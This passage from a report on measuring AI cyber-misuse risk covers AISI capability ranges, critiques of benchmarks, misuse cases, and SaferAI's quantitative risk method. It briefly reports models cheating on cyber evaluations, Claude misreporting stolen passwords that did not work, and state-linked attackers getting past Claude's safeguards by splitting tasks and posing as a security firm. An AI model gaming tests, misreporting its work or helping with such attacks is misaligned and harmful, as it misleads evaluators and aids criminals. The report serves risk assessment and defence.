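AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI set the reliability at 80 per cent and gave each model 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

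In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the slower rate the horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year, and at the faster rate almost sixfold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR's data on software engineering, a broader but related skill, give a doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a one-off jump or a faster trend.

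None of the six companies' cyber thresholds specifies a task length, so a time horizon cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold. Time horizons are more useful for planning. If they double every few months, a developer that needs half a year to build a safeguard has to start while its current model is still well below the threshold.

### The corporate and industrial ranges

AISI's main cyber range, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps are grouped into nine milestones and the aim is to steal data from a protected internal database. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and analyse unfamiliar programs, using what it gains at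 each step to take the next.

In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May the later version had completed the range in three of ten attempts. A developer that had relied on the April result to rule out such attacks would have been wrong within weeks, even though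 no new model had come out.

Token limits strongly affect these results. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, 40 times its limit for the time horizon. It found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and expects that a larger budget would improve the results further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the computing cost of a full attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85. A criminal gang could easily afford that, and a state could afford far more, so a test with a low token limit may make a model look safer than it would be in the hands of attackers who don't face that limit.

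The July tests also covered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence for this comparison than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. A model that stalls in a range may also lack the hacking skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan, and the result doesn't show which. A later joint assessment by AISI and the US government's testing body found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed US models.

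### What the ranges leave out

AISI says the main weakness of its ranges is that nobody defends them. The simulated networks have no security staff looking for intruders and none of the software that real companies use to detect and block attacks. The tests also don't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The ranges contain deliberate vulnerabilities, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

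The same success rate in a test could represent a serious threat to one company and a modest one to another, depending on how their networks are defended. In a network without alarms or other defences, an attacker can try again after failing. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, three attempts would give about a 66 per cent chance of at least one success. In a defended network, the first failed attempt could alert the security team, who might then lock the attacker out.

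The relevance of a result also depends on which threshold the developer is testing. Meta's threshold for network attacks and part of OpenAI's High threshold concern protected targets, and completing an undefended range does not show that a model can attack those. Such a range is much more like the network of the accounting firm in the ransomware example, which has no security staff of its own. Completing it suggests that once criminals have entered such a firm's server, a model could find its way through the rest of the network for them.

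RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In RAND's experiments, one model built on progress another model had already made in a target system, which saved time and money. A standard range resets for each attempt, so it would not capture this. AISI says it is developing ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response.

### Do capability tests measure risk?

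Adding defenders would make the tests more realistic, but it would not show whether criminals would choose to use a model. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that many researchers wrongly present success on a cyber task as direct evidence of risk. According to the paper, a benchmark identifies a hazard but only partly indicates how often attacks will follow. Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on how much money it saves them, whether it lets them attack more targets, how easy it is to use, and whether it helps them avoid detection.

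Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although language models can write fluent, personal emails and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, although they accept that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the technology. They also cite an argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would not measure how useful the model is to those scammers.

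Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested their approach on chatbots that help with everyday hacking tasks. They put 100 neutrally worded technical questions that an attacker might ask to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90 per cent of the questions, and between 33 and 55 per cent of the answers were correct. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate, because users still needed technical knowledge and the help saved them little money.

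Their argument about method still holds, but that rating concerned chatbots that answered one question at a time. Agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can now write and run the scripts themselves. The remaining difficulty for non-technical users is installing and running such a tool, which RAND finds is quickly becoming easier. This weakens two of the factors that kept the risk moderate in early 2025: the need for technical knowledge and the small savings.

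Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing serves as an early warning. They agree that their framework is incomplete but maintain that researchers with limited time should concentrate on the abilities most likely to cause harm.

A capability test can also rule out a threat without measuring the risk. If an attack requires a model to take over a network, and the model cannot do so even with good tools, a high token limit and no defenders, it is very unlikely to succeed against a company that is watching for attacks. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024. Failure on an easier test is more reassuring, so leaving out defenders strengthens the argument, while a low token limit weakens it because the model might have succeeded with more tokens.

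A model's success on a cyber test can show that a bottleneck has gone. If few attackers can write reliable exploits and a model can now write them, the developer has to change that part of its threat model, even if it can't say how many people will use the model this way. It then has to look at the remaining steps in the attack. In the phishing example, criminals still needed web addresses, and no test of a model's writing would have revealed that.

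### What saturated tests can decide

A test is saturated when models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is more capable. AISI's narrow suite is nearly saturated. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

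Keeping the limit lets evaluators compare models, so it is a reasonable choice for measuring a trend. But it understates what models can do for attackers, who can exceed the limit, so it is a poor way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A saturated test, which a model passes every time, still shows that the model has crossed a threshold if the company set that threshold at solving the kind of task in the test. However, the test can no longer support a claim that the model is safe, because a perfect score does not show how much more the model could do. The company would need a harder test to show that its model remains below a higher threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level.

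Evaluators can also use old tests on weaker models. AISI used its narrow tasks to work out how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Defenders can use that lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model with a given ability. A developer can also rerun the tasks with its safeguards switched on. If the score falls from near 100 per cent to near zero, the safeguards block at least straightforward requests, though a determined attacker may find a way round them.

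Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber skills, has built harder tasks from real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38 per cent) in the company's FrontierCyber suite, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). Astra left most of the challenges unsolved, so the suite can still measure improvement in later models. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so the check was not fully independent.

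Tests made up of single tasks, even hard ones, may miss what makes an attack difficult. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes, so its tests use branching scenarios in which each action depends on earlier ones. High scores can also mislead if a model finds a shortcut that avoids the intended problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

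### Evidence from real misuse

Records of actual attacks can show whether the developers' scenarios are realistic. In the cases that Rodriguez and colleagues collected, people mostly used AI for separate tasks. They looked up known vulnerabilities, researched defence organisations, improved fraudulent business emails and fixed malicious scripts. Some asked how to install an Outlook plug-in without the user noticing, and others wanted to automate the theft of data from Gmail accounts they had already broken into. These records fit a threat model in which AI assists a person who already knows what to do. They give less support to one in which a complete beginner asks for an attack and receives it.

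In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a case in which AI played a much larger part. It reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The operators divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people selected the targets and made a few key decisions. The group relied mainly on widely available hacking tools. Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

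This case does not fit neatly into either of the two ideas behind most cyber thresholds, because the attackers were not novices and did not leave the model to work alone. AI appears to have mostly saved them labour, since a few people could direct attacks on many organisations at once. A developer that tested only for zero-days or for complete autonomy could have missed this danger. The campaign also supports the criticism that developers pay too little attention to skilled groups when they set thresholds. However, the estimate of how much work the AI did is Anthropic's own, and the disclosure does not show how many of the break-ins the group could have achieved without AI.

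More recently, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* refers to a swarm of autonomous agents that carried out an entire intrusion over several days, across several separately protected systems. This is evidence that models can carry out long attacks outside a simulated network. It does not show how often criminals can do the same, or how well the victims had protected themselves.

Developers should be cautious about treating a lack of reported cases as reassuring. Companies can count only the misuse they detect, and attackers may need months to adopt a new model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda add that if open-weight models keep up with closed ones, attackers are likely to switch to them because the safeguards on open-weight models are easier to bypass. Developers would then see less of the misuse even if the total increased.

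## How can the risk of AI cyber misuse be expressed in numbers?

Because some misuse goes undetected, researchers estimate the total harm from its components, such as how many groups attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each successful attack causes. SaferAI published a method for this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure, and Murray and colleagues apply it in the cyber study that supplied the earlier ransomware scenario.

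The method has six steps. The researchers choose scenarios, divide each one into parts experts can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. They then pick tests that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how much a model with those abilities would help attackers, and combine the answers into an estimate of harm. They express all harm in US dollars to compare scenarios, although cyberattacks can also injure people.

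### The risk formula

The estimate is an expected annual loss, which is an average. If an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of costing $10 million, its expected loss is $100,000, even though no actual attack costs that amount. For a cyber scenario, the formula is:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

A gang of ten people counts as one attacker. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every necessary step:

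P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps)

The success probability for each step after the first applies only to attacks that got through the earlier steps. Suppose that half of all firms have weak security and half have strong security. An attacker has a 90 per cent chance at each of two steps against a weak firm and a 10 per cent chance against a strong one. Each step has an average success rate of 50 per cent across all firms, so multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. But 82 per cent of attackers who pass the first step also pass the second, because most of them are inside weak firms. The true chance of passing both steps is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41 per cent. Murray and colleagues therefore ask their experts to assume that the attacker has already completed the previous step.

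### An invented example

The numbers in this example are also invented. Criminal groups have to enter a company's network, take control of it and encrypt the company's files. AI helps with the first two steps but not the third.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Chance of entering the network | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
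| Chance of then taking control | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Chance of then encrypting the files | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Harm per success | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.20 |
| Expected annual loss | $60 million | $172.8 million | 2.88 |

Without AI, the groups make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed in 12 per cent of them (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). That gives 240 successful attacks and, at $250,000 each, a loss to victims of $60 million. With AI, they make 3,000 attempts and succeed in 19.2 per cent, which gives 576 successful attacks and a loss of $172.8 million. The marginal risk from AI is the difference, $112.8 million a year.

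The 2.88-fold rise is the product of three increases (1.6 × 1.5 × 1.2). The chance of success rises by a factor of 1.6, from 12 to 19.2 per cent, which Murray and colleagues call "efficacy uplift". The number of attempts rises by a factor of 1.5, which they call "volume uplift". The harm per success rises by a factor of 1.2.

Dividing the extra dollars among the changes that caused them is harder. If only the chance of success had risen, the loss would have grown by $36 million. A rise in volume alone would have added $30 million, and a rise in harm alone $12 million. These add up to $78 million, $34.8 million less than the actual increase. The remainder arises only when the changes occur together, because the additional attempts also succeed more often and do more damage.

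Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 2.88 is 1.06, which is the sum of the logarithms of the three multiples, so each source can receive a share of the total.

| Source of the rise | Multiple | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.6 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Volume of attempts | 1.5 | 0.41 | 38% |
| Harm per success | 1.2 | 0.18 | 17% |

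The shares add up to 99 per cent because of rounding. The same calculation works for the individual rows of the example. Help with entering the network accounts for 27 per cent of the rise, the largest share, followed by the extra attempts per group at 21 per cent.

Murray and colleagues calculate these shares with Shapley values, a technique from game theory. A Shapley value is a factor's average contribution across every order in which the factors could change. With logarithms the order makes no difference, so the average is the logarithm of the factor's own multiple. In their results, a factor that falls when attackers use AI receives a negative share.

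### Nine scenarios

A single formula cannot cover all cybercrime, because the numbers for a fraudster who alters invoices are very different from those for a state that sabotages a power grid. The team therefore describes each scenario by its actor, target and attack path, or "vector". It takes the actors from RAND's OC levels, the targets from the American and British governments' lists of critical sectors, and the vectors from the types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues identified. According to the methodology paper, these lists allow 560 combinations.

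The researchers narrowed down the scenarios by favouring attacks that have often happened and removing unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to give negligible help. Cybersecurity experts helped them define the remaining nine.

| Scenario | Level | Target | Path of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
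| Invoice fraud | OC1 | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altering a genuine invoice |
| Data theft | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Bought passwords, then extortion |
| Sale of access | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing, then software that steals passwords |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | A flood of traffic, sometimes with a ransom demand |
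| Small-firm ransomware | OC3 | 75 to 250 employees | Flaw in a public web application, then double extortion |
| Large-firm ransomware | OC3 | Hundreds to a few thousand employees | The same |
| Regional power utility | OC4 | About 500,000 customers | From office network to control systems, then outages |
| Large power utility | OC4 | 7 to 9 million customers | The same |
| Espionage | OC5 | Large weapons and aerospace contractor | Malware that rewrites itself, then theft of designs |

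The third condition limited the selection to scenarios in which the team already expected AI to help, so the share that show uplift is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

### The baseline without AI

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first estimated the loss without AI. Most of their data came from the two or three years before the study, when few attackers used AI effectively. They drew on police and government reports, court cases and surveys by security companies. An expert then reviewed each set of figures.

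The small-firm ransomware scenario required a long chain of judgements. To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger criminal business. They assumed that 200 of these were professional groups of about ten people, that 40 per cent of the professional groups attacked firms of this size, that 40 per cent of those used double extortion, and that 29 per cent of the remaining groups got in by exploiting a software flaw. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40.

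Changing any one of these percentages can change the answer considerably. Several of the cited sources found data theft in 83 to 96 per cent of ransomware cases, although some of those cases involved no encryption and so were not double extortion. If the true share of groups using double extortion were 80 per cent instead of 40, both the number of groups and the expected loss would double.

The study estimated the number of attempts per group per year in three ways. The estimate was 150 based on staff time, 350 based on past records of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a gang together. The study settled on 200, giving most weight to staff time. The two higher figures assume that about 10 per cent of attacks succeed, but the study's own steps give 6.4 per cent. At that rate, the two figures would be about 550 and 625, both above the study's upper bound of 500.

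To calculate the chance of success, the researchers kept only those of the 14 ATT&CK tactics where failure would end the attack. They left out evading defences because they had already counted it within other steps. They set reconnaissance and preparing tools at 100 per cent, since an attack that fails there never starts. The remaining steps ranged from 50 per cent for running malicious code to 90 per cent for collecting the data, and together they give the 6.4 per cent.

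An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. If the attacker can try two independent methods and needs only one to work, the chance of success is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), where P(A) and P(B) are the chances that each method works. If those chances are 50 and 40 per cent, for example, the chance of success is 70 per cent.

For the harm, the researchers allowed $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom, because about 30 per cent of victims pay and they put the average payment at $550,000. With the harm rounded to $0.8 million, the formula gives:

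10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, the ransom income this implies was scaled up to all affiliates, which gave about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, recorded $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The figures are close enough to suggest that the ransom income estimate is not wildly wrong. But the check does not cover recovery costs, which make up about 80 per cent of the harm in this scenario.

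Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one scenario.

### From benchmark scores to real attacks

To add AI to the baseline, Murray and colleagues use benchmark results as key risk indicators. They considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose two, often rejecting the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to mark the answers. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, as a rough measure of difficulty. BountyBench tests whether a model can detect, exploit or patch real vulnerabilities for which companies had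 paid rewards.

No data directly connect a score on either benchmark to a criminal gang's success, so experts have to judge the connection. The team first tried this in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which looked at a single step in an attack on a large American company, the creation and deployment of malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 per cent.

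The researchers chose five Cybench tasks, the easiest of which took the fastest human team seven minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. For each task, they asked experts to estimate a criminal group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that task but none harder. Each expert gave an estimate, discussed it with their group for five minutes and then gave a final estimate.

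The pilot found that the models available at the time would raise the chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. A model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. Few experts contributed to these ranges. Of the twenty invited, eleven accepted, but only seven gave estimates for every task, and the researchers excluded two of those seven for misunderstanding the question.

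The experts worked in two groups, which came to very different conclusions. For one task that took the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts left in the first group gave final estimates of 60, 55 and 60 per cent, while both experts left in the second gave 33 per cent. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such a task would help them a great deal. The second group thought real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle, and few criminals know how to use a model well.

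This disagreement has a large effect on the estimated risk. If the rest of the formula stays the same, raising this step from 25 to 33 per cent multiplies the expected loss by about 1.3, and raising it to 60 per cent multiplies the loss by 2.4. The experts all saw the same test result, so a more accurate score would not have settled the question. Murray and colleagues conclude that more capture-the-flag tasks will not help and that researchers need tests closer to real attacks, such as controlled trials.

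### Nine human experts

For the December study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. That scenario had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates and then revise them. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about any step that already had at least an 85 per cent chance of success without AI.

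For every factor and level, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They also wrote down their reasons. They then met online to discuss their differences, in a session led by skilled forecasters, and each gave a second and final round of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see each other's reasoning and answer again, without being required to agree.

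Some of the experts' main disagreements were about how criminals behave rather than about hacking. On whether AI would create more ransomware groups, several argued that the hardest part of joining the business is gaining other criminals' trust. LockBit, formerly the most active ransomware operation, had asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others replied that newcomers could use freely available old ransomware code without joining anyone. The experts agreed that AI could save a gang a great deal of time, but disagreed about whether the gang would use that time to attack more often, since more attacks might attract the police.

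The experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range of plausible values, but some did this much more consistently than others. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, and the expert apparently had not taken the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

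The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of recovery, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

### Simulated experts

The researchers could not find enough people to repeat this work for all nine scenarios, so they also used a language model to simulate experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of security professionals, such as a malware analyst or a specialist in network defence. For each factor, the model received the baseline and a benchmark task, worked through what solving the task would involve, and gave a best guess with a range. One human expert then checked all the uplift estimates for implausible values.

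These simulated experts supplied the uplift estimates for all nine scenarios. The nine humans also estimated uplift for small-firm ransomware, so the researchers could compare the two groups' estimates.

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The standard for comparison | Within 6% of the humans on average, never more than 15% away |
| Quantities | Larger increases | Often lower, by up to 70% |
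| Total risk | Much larger increases, in places more than ten times those of the simulated experts | Smaller increases |
| Harder benchmark task | Risk always rises | Risk sometimes falls |
| Spread of opinion | Wider | Narrower |

The agreement on probabilities is only partly reassuring, because many steps in this scenario already had a high chance of success, which left little room for estimates to differ. The simulated experts differed most from the humans on the factors where the humans saw the greatest potential for change, such as the number of attackers. The researchers conclude that the simulated estimates may understate the total risk.

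All five simulated experts were the same model with different instructions, so the narrow spread of their estimates may not mean that they were right to agree. Discussion also gave them little new to consider. The researchers tried a second round but used only one, because the estimates did not noticeably improve. The estimated risk occasionally fell for harder tasks, which contradicts the instruction to assume that the AI could also solve every easier task. The estimates may have depended more on whether a task resembled the attack step than on its difficulty.

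### Turning guesses into a range of losses

The next step is to combine thousands of guesses without losing the uncertainty in them. Murray and colleagues do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box holds the possible values of one quantity and arrows show which other quantities it depends on. The arrows start at the benchmark results and lead to the attack steps, the number of attackers, the attempts and the harm, and then to the total loss. A user can enter a different benchmark result and see how the total changes.

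Each expert's best guess and range define a curve showing how likely each value is. For quantities, the average of the curve is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose an expert thinks the ransom from a large company would most likely be $1 million but could be anywhere from $200,000 to $6 million. The average is then $1.7 million, well above the best guess, because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it.

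The researchers then use Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random values many times to see how often each outcome occurs. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and puts the values into the formula. For the published small-firm figures, it did this 100,000 times. Each draw uses only one expert's values because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about others, and mixing experts would hide the resulting extremes.

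The result is a range of possible expected losses, which allows statements such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that the expected annual loss exceeds $1 billion". The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year.

### What the study found

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability, that of the best models of October 2025 and that of a hypothetical model that can solve every task in the two benchmarks. Estimating the first level required some rough conversions. The leading agent on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the sum past 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.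 It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

For small-firm ransomware, the simulated experts gave the following most likely values.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the firm's server | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running code there | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
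| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

With the AI of October 2025, the first five steps of an attack each become between 3 and 22 per cent more likely to succeed. Multiplied together, these gains would raise the chance of a successful attack by about 63 per cent. This is a rough calculation because it uses the most likely values and ignores the ranges around them.

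The AI available in October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for invoice fraud, mainly because the simulated experts thought AI could already write personalized emails and gather information about victims. The study estimated further increases for a model that solves every task. The simulated experts thought that current AI could not help with sophisticated exploits in attacks on a large power utility, but that such a model probably could.

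The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, large-firm ransomware and state espionage. The researchers give two reasons. The simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and small reductions in several factors multiply just as small gains do. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the invented ransom case, the baseline average was $1.7 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess by 10 per cent, to $1.1 million, but gives a range of only $800,000 to $1.4 million, the average falls by about a third, to $1.1 million.

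The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful. In the same estimates, AI raised the chance that a ransomware attack on a large firm would succeed. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed suggests that at least one state-linked group found AI useful.

The largest source of the increase in risk was the number of attackers in some scenarios and the harm or the chance of success in others. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. The total number of attempts across all attackers rose most for invoice fraud and data theft.

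The paired ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign of "target uplift", meaning a move to larger and better-defended victims. AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. The results for power utilities were mixed. As AI improved, the number of attackers grew more for large utilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

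The study is inconsistent about which stages of an attack AI helps most. Its summary lists three leading tactics: Execution (running malicious code), Impact (such as encrypting files) and Initial Access. Its results section lists five, adding Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. In the small-firm scenario, the researchers asked for new estimates only for these five tactics, because the others already had a success rate of at least 85 per cent. The list therefore partly reflects which questions they asked. The pattern also varied between scenarios, and in some the estimated chance of Initial Access fell when attackers used AI.

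Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the study's "state of the art" results are out of date. The estimates for a model that solves every benchmark task may now be more relevant, but they are also less certain, because the range of possible losses widened in almost every scenario as AI became more capable. The human experts in particular allowed for very large losses that the simulated experts did not.

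### Other ways to calculate the risk

Rodriguez and colleagues estimate the resources that each stage of an attack requires, while SaferAI's researchers estimate how likely each stage is to succeed. Murray and colleagues suggest that likelihood can identify the same bottlenecks and may suit more kinds of risk. However, measuring resources has an advantage when attackers are skilled. If a group nearly always succeeds at a step but needs three weeks to do it, AI could reduce that to a day without changing the probability of success. SaferAI's formula would reflect this benefit only if an expert remembered to raise the number of attempts.

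Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), whose approach the SaferAI team also describes, use broad bands instead of precise figures. They multiply the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. They then place the likelihood and severity of the harm on a ten-level scale whose bands span orders of magnitude. This is easier for the experts and avoids false precision. But a rise like the one in the invented example, from $60 million to $172.8 million, could fall within a single band, and the assessment would then not show that the loss had almost tripled.

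A third approach, by Barrett and colleagues (2025), combines evidence about threats with evidence about how well a developer's safeguards work. SaferAI's cyber estimates leave safeguards out, but Murray and colleagues propose adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets full access to the model. That factor would have to apply only to the increase in loss caused by AI, because criminals whom the safeguards stop can still attack as they did before. In the invented example, even perfect safeguards would leave a loss of $60 million a year.

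## What do risk numbers add to qualitative judgement?

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that assessments of frontier AI risk still rely mainly on model tests, incident records, and expert judgement. Supporters of numerical estimates think adding them could show how much a safeguard reduces risk, put different threats on one scale, reveal where experts disagree, indicate which tests to build next, and let a regulator state a limit in terms of harm.

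Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first.

### Measuring safeguards and comparing threats

A developer can use a risk estimate to put a value on a safeguard. In the invented ransomware example, AI added $112.8 million a year to the victims' losses. If safeguards removed three-quarters of that increase, the developer could compare the remaining $28.2 million with a limit.

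The share of harm that a classifier removes is hard to measure. A classifier that blocks 75 per cent of harmful requests does not remove 75 per cent of the harm, because an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 25 per cent chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to include safeguards in the calculation. It estimates that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to cyber losses worldwide if any customer could use it online. To reduce this to $1 billion, the company offering the model would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the level under unrestricted access.

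This gives the designers of safeguards a target, but it does not show that any company meets it. Auditors would need to know how often false identities pass a company's checks, users get round refusals, and criminals take over legitimate accounts. Anterola and colleagues warn that some of these data may not be public, and they cite no source for their figures on how much each form of access reduces the harm.

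A common scale should also help a developer compare invoice fraud, which causes many small losses, with sabotage of a power utility, which may be rare but very expensive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a broader comparison, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more if current trends continue. Such harm could be, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, five areas remained above 10 per cent, including "weapons & cyberattacks". Because this is a single area, a developer cannot use the result to choose between work on weapons and work on cyberattacks. The results also depend heavily on the units, since treating the two examples of catastrophe as equivalent would value a life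 at $100,000.

Rankings can also come from the assumptions. About 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, but Anterola and colleagues describe the large share of simple attacks as a modelling choice. They chose the figures for each type of attack so that they would add up to an assumed global total. The 73 per cent is therefore weak evidence that developers should deal with these attacks first. A comparison is safer when most of the assumptions stay the same, as when an analyst compares one gang's attacks with and without a safeguard.

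### Expert disagreement and the choice of tests

Numbers have worked better for locating disagreement. In SaferAI's pilot study, two groups of experts saw the same test result but disagreed about how well criminals could use the model. Nobody would have noticed this disagreement if both groups had only called the uplift "significant".

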